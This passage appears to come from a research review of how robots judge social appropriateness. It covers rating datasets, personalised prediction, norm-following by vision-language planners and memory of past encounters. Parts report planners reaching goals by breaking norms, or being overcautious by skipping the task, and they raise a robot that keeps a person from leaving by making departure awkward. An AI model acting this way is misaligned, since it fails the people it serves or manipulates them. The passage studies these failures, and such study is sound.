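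The researchers trained a small neural network to turn the 29 numbers into a score for each action. On 100 scenes it had not seen, its root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.46 points. That is a good result on a five-point scale, but the network was predicting the average score for a scene, which is much easier than predicting one person's score.

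### GRACE: adding explanations

MannersDB+ extends the dataset to three robots: Pepper, the much smaller Nao, and PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms. It has 1,000 scenes for each robot, and people rated nine actions. Each scene has about 3 opinions instead of the original dataset's 15, so the averages are less reliable.

Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) used it in *GRACE* to test whether a language model's general knowledge could help. They borrowed a method from Zhang and Soh's *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). Software describes the scene in words (for example, six people in the room, four of them in a group), and a language model picks one of five answers, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". GRACE averages the answers' scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each answer, so 60% for "appropriate" (4) and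 40% for "neutral" (3) gives a score of 3.6.

GRACE first uses a classifier to predict whether people would agree about the scene. It keeps the language model's scores if they would, and otherwise corrects the scores using a person's explanation, such as that a child is next to the robot. It codes the explanation on seven topics, including safety, crowding and the robot's distance from people. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, combines these codes with the language model's nine scores to produce corrected scores. The same network can also generate an explanation from a set of scores.

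GPT-4o alone had an RMSE of 1.37 against people's scores and a correlation of 0.34 with them. A network like the one in *Mind Your Manners!* had an RMSE of 1.21 and a correlation of 0.42, and GRACE had an RMSE of 1.10 and a correlation of 0.52. To isolate the effect of the explanations, Doğan and colleagues also trained an autoencoder to correct GPT-4o's scores without using explanations. Its error was 1.21, compared with 1.09 for GRACE on the same data.

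The choice of language model hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst of the five on its own, at 1.59, but GRACE brought it down to 1.09 as well. So most of the useful information seems to have come from people's scores and explanations rather than the language model.

The explanations also gave GRACE an advantage that a robot might not have. Each one came from the person whose scores GRACE was predicting, who wrote it to justify those scores. An explanation like "The robot is too close to people" already suggests a low rating. A robot would have to ask for the explanation before acting, and it could almost as easily ask whether to vacuum. Still, an explanation might be worth asking for, because it helps with all nine actions.

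Knowing when to ask is harder. The best classifier for identifying scenes on which people disagree had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on MannersDB and 0.56 on MannersDB+, compared with 0.5 for guessing. People who tried the same task did no better than guessing.

### What an average hides

Suppose six people rate two things that a robot could do while guests are in the living room. These ratings are invented:

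| Action | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee | Eli | Fay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Pick up toys | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |

A robot that picks the action with the highest average rating will vacuum, although two of the six people, Eli and Fay, find that very inappropriate and nobody objects to picking up the toys. The average of 3.67 also doesn't match anyone's opinion of vacuuming. If Eli and Fay live in the house and the others are visiting, the robot has made a bad choice.

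AI models can be very good at predicting average ratings of appropriateness. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 Americans' ratings of 555 everyday situations, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any single participant's own scores were. It made some strange mistakes, such as predicting 3.0 out of 9 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7. The ratings were of people's behaviour, not robots', and predicting an average doesn't show how one person's judgement differs from another's.

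In *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 100 people read descriptions of home situations, chose the action they would most want from a companion robot, and marked others as appropriate or inappropriate. Across the 210 situations, the most popular action got only 51.5% of the choices on average, but people who chose a different action may still have considered the most popular one appropriate. In one situation, 12 of 17 people considered it appropriate for a robot with a low battery to keep someone company quietly, but only one person preferred it. Most wanted the robot to go and charge.

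Some datasets remove disagreement on purpose. In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) label robot behaviours as proper or improper by majority vote and send those with low agreement to experts, who may discard them. This makes the test cleaner, but it can remove the cases in which a robot most needs help. To keep some of the disagreement, they also propose measuring the probability that a model agrees with a randomly chosen rater. If raters split four to two, as they did over vacuuming, no answer can score more than two thirds.

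### StARS: predicting each person's score

*StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) predicts a person's ratings of robot actions the way a streaming service predicts their ratings of films, from their other ratings and those of people with similar tastes. Scenes take the place of films, and StARS predicts a separate score for each action in a scene.

The model uses matrix factorisation, which learns a list of numbers for each person, each scene and each action. To predict a score, it multiplies the three lists together entry by entry and adds up the results. It then adds offsets for people who generally give high or low scores and for scenes that generally receive them. Suppose one entry tracked sensitivity to noise, and was 1 for Eli, 2 for a scene with guests and −1 for vacuuming. It would lower Eli's predicted score for vacuuming around guests by 2 points. If Ana's entry was 0, it would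 not change her score. In practice, the entries rarely have such a clear meaning.

With only about three ratings per scene, the model can't learn much about a scene from ratings alone. StARS therefore includes a neural network that computes a second list from the scene's features. The model adds this list to the one learned from ratings, and also uses it directly in the prediction, where it has the same effect for everyone.

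Ozbey and colleagues compared five models that predict scores from the scene alone with versions that included StARS. Adding StARS improved all five on MannersDB+. The best model's RMSE fell from 1.26 to 1.09, and its correlation with people's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.57. StARS also helped on SocNav1, a robot navigation dataset, but the best model's correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.94, because the scene alone already predicted scores well and left little for personal taste to explain.

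These gains show that disagreement over appropriateness is not just noise, but they may overstate how well StARS would work in a new home. The researchers divided the data by individual rating, so most test scenes also had ratings from other people in the training data. A robot will usually face a scene that nobody has rated. GRACE's test was stricter in this respect because it kept all of a scene's ratings together. Both systems reached about 1.09, but that doesn't mean they are equally good. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning people's tastes and how much from learning that some people give low scores to everything.

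A robot has no ratings from a newcomer, so it would need to collect some or use other information about the person. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) tried a 78-item questionnaire covering personality, trust in robots and similar traits. Ten people then chose their preferred robot actions in 1,800 scenes. Adding questionnaire information raised one model's score for predicting those choices from 64% to 74%. That figure is optimistic because the researchers report results from whichever profile setting worked best for each combination of person and model.

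People's preferences may not be stable enough to predict very accurately. Xu and colleagues showed each participant one situation twice. Of the 99 people with usable answers, 56 chose a different action the second time, so a model that predicted everyone's first answer perfectly would have been wrong about most of the second answers. Some of the 56 were probably not paying attention, but one repeated question isn't enough to tell how many.

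### Learning new places without forgetting old ones

A robot that has learned about living rooms may later have to work in an office. Training its model only on office scenes tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the study of how to prevent this.

*Mind Your Manners!* taught networks the 16 actions one at a time. An ordinary network's error roughly doubled, from 0.46 when it learned all the actions together to 0.97. The paper also tested a Bayesian neural network, which estimates the uncertainty of each of its weights. Changing the less uncertain weights more slowly limited the rise in error, which went from 0.48 to 0.63. Some of the increase in both networks may be due to having less training data for each action.

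Another approach, called replay, is to store some old examples and mix them with the new ones. *Federated Learning of Socially Appropriate Agent Behaviours in Simulated Home Environments* (Checker, Churamani and Gunes, 2024) simulated several robots that learned separately and shared changes to their models but not their data, which would help protect people's privacy at home. With two robots, replay gave the lowest error after they had learned both halves of MannersDB. However, the dataset is so small that the robots could store almost all of the first half, whereas a robot recording video for months could not keep nearly as much of its earlier data.

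Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, extended the problem from new actions to new places. The same arrangement of people can require different behaviour in different places, since people crowded into a living room may be at a party, while people crowded into an office may be in a meeting. The model learns from pictures instead of a list of features, and it learns about a home, two large offices, a hallway, a meeting room and a small office, in that order.

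The model makes two versions of each picture. One shows only the people, pets and robot on a blank background, and the other shows the room with boxes covering everyone in it. Ten decoy boxes make it harder to infer where people were standing. Separate neural networks process the two versions, and a final network combines the results into scores for nine actions. For replay, the model keeps 60 old examples, about 5% of the training set, divided equally among the places it has seen.

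The tests used 2,000 simulated scenes with Pepper and the average rating for each. The model had an RMSE of 0.78 and a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings. Among the other methods, a continual-learning method adapted from computer vision had the highest correlation, 0.39, but its RMSE was 1.42. Three small vision-language models, which take in images and text, had RMSEs of 0.84 to 0.86, yet one of them had a negative correlation with people's ratings. A low RMSE is therefore weak evidence here that a model has learned what is appropriate, since a model can apparently get close to 0.86 without telling good situations from bad ones.

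Karpinski and colleagues also removed parts of their model to see which mattered:

| Version | RMSE | Correlation | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split picture, replay | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Whole picture, replay | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Split picture, no replay | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Whole picture, no replay | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Forgetting is the average rise in error on earlier places after the model has learned later ones. Replay, which stores a few dozen old examples, reduced it by 0.06, while splitting the picture reduced it by only 0.02. The effect of splitting on RMSE was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. When the models could learn all six places at once, the version with whole pictures did slightly better, at 0.75 against 0.76. Splitting the picture may help a little with remembering, but most of the reduction in forgetting came from replay.

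### From a score to a constraint

A planner can turn predicted scores into a constraint by considering only actions that meet a threshold, such as a predicted score of at least 3. For a soft constraint, it can instead penalise an action for every point its predicted score falls below the threshold.

A threshold on the average has the same problem as the average. In the invented example, a threshold of 3.5 would allow the robot to vacuum and forbid it to pick up toys. The designer could instead forbid any action that more than one person in the room would probably rate 1 or 2. That rule requires predicting each person's rating and deciding whose ratings should count.

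If the threshold is too low, the robot does things that people find inappropriate, and if it is too high, the robot leaves the floor dirty. The right level depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose an unwelcome action is four times as bad as a needless refusal. If the action has probability p of being unwelcome, the expected harm is 4p from acting and 1 − p from refusing, so the robot should act only if p is below 20%.

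How high the threshold must be depends on the size of the model's errors. Suppose that a rating below 3 means "unwelcome", and that errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 1.09, the best result for StARS on MannersDB+. An action with a predicted score of 3.5 then has about a 32% chance of being unwelcome, which is too high. Lowering the chance to 20% would require a threshold of about 3.9, or about 4.1 with the scene-only model's error of 1.26. A better model would therefore let the robot do somewhat more at the same level of risk. These figures are rough, because real ratings are whole numbers between 1 and 5.

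Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Carrying hot soup past a toddler at the wrong moment is worse than an awkward greeting, so the robot should require a higher score before doing it. RMSE can't show whether a model is good enough for this purpose, because it treats predicting 4.5 when the true score is 5 the same as predicting 3.25 when it is 2.75, even though only the second error makes the robot do something it shouldn't.

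Xu and colleagues measure this kind of error more directly, by counting how often a model picks an action that someone has marked as inappropriate. GPT-5.6-sol answered each question as 16 different personalities, and the most common answer was used. It matched people's first choices only 41% of the time, but they had rejected just 11.7% of its picks. A simpler method, which picked the available action that was most popular overall regardless of the situation, matched first choices more often than random picking did (15.4% against 10.3%), but people also rejected its picks more often (44.7% against 37.3%). A model can therefore get better at predicting what people like and still pick more actions they object to.

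### Pictures are not encounters

All these results are about predicting what people say about pictures or written descriptions, so they don't show that people would accept the robot in person. As in video studies, the robot's behaviour doesn't affect the people who rate it. *Mind Your Manners!* acknowledges that simulated scenes probably miss details that matter in real scenes. Its raters preferred the robot to vacuum further from people, but extra distance didn't reliably please participants in the *RESONATE* trials.

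The robot's task is also easier in most of these studies than it would be in a home. The simulator supplies the exact distance to the nearest child, and the researchers supply a short list of actions to score. A real robot would have to estimate that distance from its sensors and might also have to detect when an unstated norm applies.

Video would help with some of this. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) trains a metric on people's ratings of a robot's whole route, along with information about its task and surroundings, so the metric can at least account for a robot that starts politely and then cuts someone off.

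*Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gao et al., 2018) went further by having 12 people face a physical Pepper robot. Each participant stood talking with an experimenter while the robot approached, then swapped places with the experimenter for another approach. They filled in the same questionnaire that the researchers had used in an earlier study without the physical robot, so the answers could be compared. The sample was small and mostly computer science students, but the same design would suit models trained on MannersDB.

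Doğan, Ozbey, Karpinski and their colleagues all leave trials with physical robots or in real settings to future work. Ozbey and colleagues point out that people in such trials may not give ratings. They suggest starting with a model trained on existing ratings and adjusting it whenever someone corrects or interrupts the robot.

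## Do planners built on vision-language models follow norms nobody states?

Systems such as GRACE score how appropriate an action would be when someone asks. A robot told to collect a parcel has to recognise, without being asked, that the people at the counter are a queue and that it should join the end. A model could classify queue-jumping as rude when asked and still produce a plan that jumps the queue when its instructions mention only the parcel.

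Many robot planners now run on vision-language models. The model receives an image from the robot's camera and an instruction, then writes a list of actions for the robot. Its training text contains plenty about manners, so the main doubt is whether the model applies them when nobody mentions them.

Research on physical hazards gives a reason to doubt that planners follow unstated norms. In *CAPSafe* (2026), several models caught over 91% of unsafe actions when they judged actions one at a time. Qwen3-32B had the best overall results on that task, but its safety rate was only 51.65% when it made the plans itself. Some drop is expected, since a long plan gives a model many chances to make a mistake.

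### NormAct

*NormAct* applies a similar test to social norms. It has 550 simulated first-person scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road or asking a stranger for directions. In every scene, the robot can reach its goal either by following a norm or by breaking it, and the basic instruction mentions only the goal. The planner sees the scene and a copy with the objects numbered. It picks from a fixed list of actions, such as walking to an object, picking it up, speaking to someone, knocking on a door or waiting. It gets up to three rounds of planning, with a new picture after each.

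The planner gets separate scores for goal and norm, both based only on its actions, so it gets no credit for writing that one should be polite. A planner that reaches the right bin but crosses the road in the wrong place passes on the goal and fails on the norm.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene with three levels of guidance. The lowest level gave only the goal ("Please go to the trash bin across the road"). The next added a category cue, which is a broad reminder ("Please follow traffic rules"). The highest added the specific rule, to use the crosswalk.

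When given only the goal, the planners reached it in 67.4% of trials, kept the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm. The category cue raised compliance with the norm to 43.9% and the share of trials in which planners did both to 34.5%. The specific rule raised these figures to 63.8% and 50.6%.

### The ball in the bedroom

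In one of the eleven tasks, the robot is visiting a friend, who asks for help finding his ball. The ball is in someone else's bedroom, and the door is open. The robot can go in and take the ball, or stay out and tell the friend where it is.

When the instruction contained only the friend's request, the planners reached the goal in 45.3% of the 150 trials but kept the norm in only one trial. A broad reminder of the kind of norm involved raised compliance to 16.7%. When the instruction said not to enter someone else's bedroom without permission, compliance rose to 71.3%, but the planners both kept the norm and reached the goal in only 47.3% of trials. In another 24%, they kept the norm but didn't help find the ball.

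The same effect was larger when the robot was lost and had to ask for directions. Two people were talking, and a third stood nearby with nothing to do. Telling the planners not to interrupt conversations raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but it lowered the share of trials in which the robot both complied and completed its task from 56% to 42.7%. In half of all trials, the robot avoided interrupting the conversation by not speaking to anyone. The corridor robot with a hard distance limit similarly kept its distance by never getting past.

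In some tasks, stating the specific rule helped little, or no more than a general reminder did. Planners crossed the road properly in 37.3% of trials without guidance and in 38.7% when told to use the crosswalk. They waited their turn in 9.3% of queue trials without guidance, 35.3% when reminded about social order, and 32% when told not to cut in line. A likely reason is that both norms require the robot to go to a particular place, so the planner has to find the crosswalk or the end of the queue in the picture and include it in the plan.

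A planner can also understand a request and give it too little weight. In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and Li (2025) gave models tasks with an explicit request for privacy. The models put finishing the task ahead of the request in up to 86% of cases. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than those in *NormAct*.

### Do the planners fail to notice?

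The *NormAct* researchers conclude that the main difficulty is noticing the evidence that makes a norm relevant, such as a running tap, and not a lack of general knowledge about norms. They base this on further tests with Gemini 3 Pro, in which they gave it three other kinds of help:

- A scene description, written by a person, lists relevant facts without stating the norm.
- Retrieved norms are the five closest matches from NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 norms for particular situations.
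- A generated cue comes from NormPredictor, a small vision-language model that looks at the picture and suggests which norm applies.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category cue | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Scene description | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
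| Generated cue | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Giving the planner scene descriptions tripled its compliance, while giving it retrieved norms barely changed it. We would expect this if the planner had already learned the norms but failed to detect the relevant evidence in the scene, although this argument has several problems.

First, some of the descriptions hint at the norm. The one for the bedroom includes the instruction to "consider whether you should enter although the bedroom door is open", which almost states the norm. The one for asking directions mentions that someone nearby seems to be available. Others are more neutral, such as the one that mentions the running tap. But even there, a person who knew the norm chose which facts to include, so the description also shows the planner what matters. A description of everything in the scene would have been a useful comparison.

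Second, nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant. Five irrelevant norms wouldn't help a planner even if it failed only because it didn't know the right ones. The specific rule better tests what happens when the planner gets the right norm, and it worked slightly better than the scene description.

The category cue doubled compliance, although it contains neither the rule nor any facts about the scene. Its effect is therefore even harder to explain as the correction of a perceptual failure. In many scenes, Gemini 3 Pro could find the evidence without further help once the cue indicated what kind of norm mattered.

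NormPredictor's results also suggest that identifying the right norm doesn't ensure that a planner will follow it and reach its goal. NormPredictor identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes overall and in 94% of the bedroom scenes. Yet Gemini 3 Pro, given those cues, kept the norm and reached the goal in only 16% of the bedroom scenes. When the researchers hid the picture from NormPredictor, so that it had to infer the norm from the goal, compliance was 36.7%, compared with 21.6% with no help. But the planner both kept the norm and reached the goal less often, in 15.8% of scenes. NormPredictor's training pictures covered the same eleven tasks, so these results don't show that it could identify a norm it hadn't trained on.

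The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini sort the three planners' failures by cause. Failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of trials with no cue to 12.5% with the specific rule, while failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. This supports the idea that planners often fail to recall the norm. But the label for failing to infer a norm covers both planners that didn't detect the tap and planners that detected it but didn't infer that they should turn it off. The labels are also rough, since a reviewer who could see GPT-4o-mini's answers agreed with 97 out of 120.

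I would be careless to read all this as a problem with eyesight.

The results fit better with a planner that often has the knowledge and the evidence but doesn't connect them when the instruction is only about a ball. If so, a standing reminder might help more than a better camera. But the reminders in *NormAct* were tailored to each task, so it is unclear whether a general instruction to be considerate would work as well.

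### Judging without acting

*NormAct* never asked the planners to judge the scenes in which they acted, so it can't show directly that they break norms they would recognise. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) has a better design for this, though it concerns physical hazards. It tests whether the same eleven models can both recognise a hazard when asked and deal with it during a task. It also supplies the correct earlier actions at each step, so an earlier mistake can't keep a model from reaching the hazard.

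The evidence on judgement of social behaviour comes from separate tests. RobotEQ (Fang and colleagues) uses still pictures. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 403 videos of people talking to Jibo, a tabletop robot, in homes and student accommodation. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 357 first-person video clips of real encounters, such as shopping at a market.

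| Test | Task | Source of the right answers | Models tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobotEQ, by Fang and colleagues | Label a robot's possible actions as proper or improper | Majority vote of at least three annotators | Include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5: 73.9 out of 100 (people: 89.6) |
| SHREC, by Lee and colleagues | Label the robot's behaviour as a social error, a competence or neither | Three trained annotators | 18, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 32% (people: 57%) |
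| AIRIS, by Zhou and colleagues | Answer 8,000 questions about cues, intentions, responses and outcomes | Annotators and experts, partly working from an AI model's proposals | 45, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.726 out of 1 |

The RobotEQ score is a macro-F1, which gives proper and improper actions equal weight, so a model can't do well by approving of everything. Random answers would score just under 50. Two of the *NormAct* planners did moderately well on this test, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 71.5 and GPT-5.4 scoring 71.2. RobotEQ and *NormAct* differ too much in scenes and scoring to subtract one result from the other, but both models were clearly better than chance at judging behaviour when asked.

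RobotEQ also offers some support for the view that strong models already have general knowledge of norms. Fang and colleagues gave models a document about proper behaviour for the robot's role. On the synthetic pictures, this raised the score of a weaker model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash, from 60.3 to 69.2, but GPT-5.5's score barely changed, from 72.4 to 72.2. In its remaining errors, GPT-5.5 was sometimes too permissive and sometimes too cautious. It approved of loudly ordering a child away from dangerous medicines, and it was reluctant to have a robot close the door on a man changing his clothes.

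In a second RobotEQ task, models had to pick suitable places or paths marked on a picture. A planner needs a similar skill to find the end of a queue. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest among the models at 60.5, compared with 55.6 for GPT-5.5 and 84.4 for people. Weakness at this task could help explain why stating the rule helped so little with queues and road crossings in *NormAct*.

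SHREC's results are much worse. In one clip, the person leaves the room and Jibo carries on with its face-recognition routine. None of the 18 models beat random guessing among three labels, which would be right about a third of the time. They did better when told that a clip contained an error. Given some worked examples, GPT-4o chose the right explanation from five options 55% of the time, compared with 63% for people, and the right correction 48% of the time, compared with 54% for people. This fits the idea that models are better at explaining a norm than at detecting that it applies. However, the wrong options came from other clips, so a model could sometimes rule them out because they didn't match the conversation.

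A newer model has not done much better. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, a model specialised for robots, on one of SHREC's three parts. The model labelled 29.6% of clips correctly from the transcript and 31.1% with a still frame added. It tended to credit the robot with competence in stretches of conversation where the annotators had marked nothing.

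AIRIS comes closest to the decisions a robot has to make, because it gives models only what has happened so far and has them choose what to do next. The best model scored 0.923 for assessing whether a finished encounter had followed social norms, but such high scores can mislead because violations were rare in the clips. The best score for detecting violations was only 0.589.

Models did far worse at choosing a complete response, which meant deciding whether to step in, what kind of action to take and exactly what to do or say. The best model got all three right only 14.7% of the time. Several models scored exactly 14.4%, and their scores for deciding whether to step in match those of a model that always stays out, so never responding would do almost as well as the best model.

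Models also tended to infer intentions too early. When the annotators thought it was too soon to tell what someone wanted, Gemini 3.7 Flash still named a specific intention 42% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%. A robot that did this might hand a customer something they were only glancing at. Having models reason at length before answering didn't reliably help. It left Qwen3.6-27B's overall score almost unchanged and lowered Qwen3.6-35B's by 6.4 points.

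AIRIS still uses multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether a model would think of the right response unprompted. The closest evidence for newer models that have to act comes from *NormGym*. In its trials, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a violation 44% of the time when it had to work out an arbitrary norm and 90.7% of the time when it was told the norm.

### What the scenes leave out

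The researchers built every scene in *NormAct* to offer a way of reaching the goal that breaks a norm, and they weighted all eleven tasks equally, so the 24.7% average doesn't estimate how often a real robot would behave well. Compliance without guidance was zero on two tasks, putting a mop back after use and washing a bowl after eating. Without those two, the average would be about 30%. Both norms require the robot to act after reaching its goal, but a trial ends as soon as the planner decides that the task is complete, so a person who left the bowl to wash later would fail too.

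Every scene in *NormAct* also contains a norm that applies, so a planner never faces people who stand near a counter without queuing, where waiting behind them would be a mistake. *NormAct* detects excessive caution only when it stops the robot from reaching its goal. RobotEQ and AIRIS test for excessive caution better because both include cases in which a robot should step in.

The simulation also leaves out many of the job's difficulties. A planner can command the robot to pick up a cup without computing how to move its arm, and the cameras have no noise. The scenes are too short for relationships to develop. A robot whose planner does well in them could still stop awkwardly in front of a family, as one did at the airport.

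The developers also chose the norms themselves, and some of their scoring rules are debatable. In the bedroom task, the specific instruction forbids entering without permission, but the written scoring rule counts any entry as a violation, even if the robot asks first. Some hosts would find it odd if a guest who had agreed to look for a ball stood in the doorway and pointed at it. Ratings from people who watched both versions would show which violations they mind and how much, whereas *NormAct* counts an unwashed bowl and a walk into traffic as one violation each.

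## How should past encounters change what a robot does next?

Most of the planners described so far evaluate an action only by the robot's current situation. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner, for example, gives interrupting someone a weight of 5 whether it is the first interruption or the tenth. But people remember earlier interruptions, and may forgive a robot the first time and be angry the third, even if the situation is otherwise the same.

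Suppose a robot reminds a woman called Ruth to drink water. On Monday it speaks while she is on the phone, and she asks it not to. On Tuesday it does the same, and she asks again. On Wednesday she is on the phone again when the reminder is due.

A rule that looks only at the present is a function c(s, a), the social cost of action a in state s. The state (Ruth is on the phone and a reminder is due) and the action (speak now) are the same on all three days, so the cost must be the same too. If it is low enough to allow Monday's interruption, it also allows Wednesday's. If it is high enough to prevent Wednesday's, it also prevents Monday's, when the robot had no reason to think that Ruth would mind. To treat the two days differently, the rule has to become c(s, a, h), where h summarises the interaction history. After each encounter, the robot updates the summary:

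new h = u(old h, s, a, r)

Here r is the person's reaction and u is the update method the designer chooses. A designer could instead add the history to the state and keep writing c(s, a), but the robot would still have to store that history. SONAR's greeting rule already uses a very small h, which records only whether the robot has greeted the person yet.

Let h be the number of times Ruth has asked her robot not to interrupt, and let the penalty for speaking during a call be 2 + 3h. Waiting until she hangs up has a penalty of 4, because she may forget to drink. On Monday, h is 0 and the penalty for speaking is 2, so the robot speaks. Ruth objects, which raises h to 1 and the penalty for speaking to 5, so the robot waits on Tuesday.

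The formula needs a limit on the penalty for interrupting. If the reminder is for a heart tablet and the penalty for waiting is 10, the robot will still interrupt after two complaints, when the penalty for interrupting is 8, but not after three, when it is 11. Ruth's complaints about water reminders would then stop her from hearing about her tablet. The designer could cap the penalty for interrupting at 8 or count complaints about the two reminders separately.

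The robot's choice on Monday also affects its later penalties. Suppose it expects to interrupt two calls later in the week for the tablet. If Ruth objects on Monday, the penalty for each of those interruptions will rise by 3, so the full penalty for Monday's reminder is 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, and the robot should have waited. A planner that counts only Monday's penalty leaves out these later increases, so it will interrupt Ruth too readily for a glass of water.

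Repetition also changes what Ruth infers about the robot. She can put Monday's interruption down to a mistake, but by Wednesday the robot seems to be ignoring her. Esterwood and Robert (2022) list ignoring feedback and acting against a person's wishes as possible violations of benevolence, the part of trust that concerns whether the robot means well. They note that researchers had not explicitly studied such violations in robots. *Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice* (2025) gives some reason to think that these violations do lasting damage. People's views of a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered when the partner explained a violation as an error, but only their view of its ability recovered when it explained the violation as a choice. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

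### What the robot could remember

A full recording of every encounter would be a poor choice for the interaction history h, because the robot would have to search it before each action. Designers can shorten the recording in several ways.

| Choice of h | What it holds after Ruth's two complaints | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Log of events | The time of each interruption and what she said | What her words cover, such as whether they apply to video calls |
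| User profile | "Don't interrupt phone calls" | When she said it, and whether she still means it |
| Estimate of trust | A score that has fallen twice | The reason it fell |
| Model of beliefs and emotions | Her estimated annoyance and her belief that the robot ignores her | The events themselves, once her annoyance fades |

A profile can also include traits that affect how someone responds to a robot's mistakes. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that people who are generally quick to trust were more receptive to a robot's apologies, and it recommends that robots assess this trait.

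A trust estimate is compact and easy to update. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) mentions Bayesian models, which revise the estimate after each piece of evidence, and planners that account for how the robot's actions will affect trust. Failures usually affect trust more than successes do, by a factor of about 1.5 according to a meta-analysis Kalluri cites.

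A single score doesn't record which actions succeeded or failed. Suppose each success adds 4 points and each failure removes 6, so that three successes and two failures cancel out. A robot that has found Ruth's glasses three times and interrupted her phone calls twice then has the same score as one she has never met. The robot can't learn from this score that it should keep quiet during her calls.

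A high trust score doesn't show that the robot is doing well. In Kalluri's simulation of human-robot teams, the scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust of any scenario (73.2) and the lowest task success (33.4%). The people were simulated too, so this shows only that trust can be high when performance is poor under the model's assumptions. But it is a good reason not to let a robot act more freely whenever its trust estimate rises.

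The designer also has to decide whether a robot should respond only to its own past encounters or also to those of other robots. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compared ways for a robot to account for a failed delivery, and gave the robot a different name in each trial so that participants would associate each way of talking with a separate robot. A hospital with ten identical delivery robots can't assume that people will tell them apart. If patients blame all ten for one robot's mistake, the robots need a shared history.

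### Modelling what the person thinks and feels

Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *Leveraging Systems and Control Theory for Social Robotics*, built the most detailed of these, a mathematical model of a person's beliefs, goals and emotions. They tested it with Nao, a small humanoid robot that gave people chess puzzles to solve. The model tracked whether the person thought the puzzles were difficult, whether they wanted to quit or skip a puzzle, and how bored and frustrated they were. It represented each of these as a number from −1 to 1.

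The model updates each emotion and goal in steps:

next value = 0.9 × current value + weighted effects of the other beliefs, goals and emotions

The 0.9 is the share of frustration that carries over from one step to the next, so with no other influences, frustration would halve in about seven steps. The researchers used lower values for participants whom 0.9 did not fit well. The value for beliefs is 0, so after each puzzle the model estimates from scratch how difficult the person thinks the puzzles are. It learns the other weights separately for each person.

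After each puzzle, the robot chose one of six difficulty levels for the next and decided whether to perform a short reward, such as a dance. That gave it 12 options. For each, the model predicted the person's next state, and the robot picked the option with the lowest value of:

|perceived difficulty| + wish to quit + wish to skip + boredom + frustration

The absolute value penalises a puzzle that seems too easy as much as one that seems too hard. These are soft constraints, because the robot can accept some frustration in return for less boredom. A designer could also set a hard limit on predicted frustration, but it would be only as reliable as the prediction.

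Ten people each took part in three sessions. The researchers used the first two to fit the model. In the third, each person spent 35 minutes with the model-based robot and 35 minutes with a robot that chose at random, in varying order. Average boredom was −0.46 with the model-based robot and −0.14 with the random one, and people also had less desire to quit or skip puzzles with the model-based robot. Frustration was nearly the same (−0.47 and −0.45). Eight of the ten thought the model-based robot was more aware of their state of mind.

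Random choice is a weak baseline, and a simple rule, such as setting a harder puzzle whenever the person solves one quickly, might have done just as well as the model. The model's predictions were also less precise than the reported error suggests. The mean squared error of 0.067, or 1.7% of the maximum possible, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is nearly as large as the 0.32 improvement in boredom.

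The robot also relied on people to answer on-screen questions about how they felt, and it used their answers to correct the model during the session. This works between chess puzzles, but asking Ruth whether her robot interrupts too much would itself interrupt her.

The choice of objective also matters, because a robot that minimises someone's wish to leave may do so either by being good company or by making it awkward to go. The difference is small in a chess session, but a companion robot for a lonely person should not treat every wish to be left alone as an error to correct.

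### When apologies stop working

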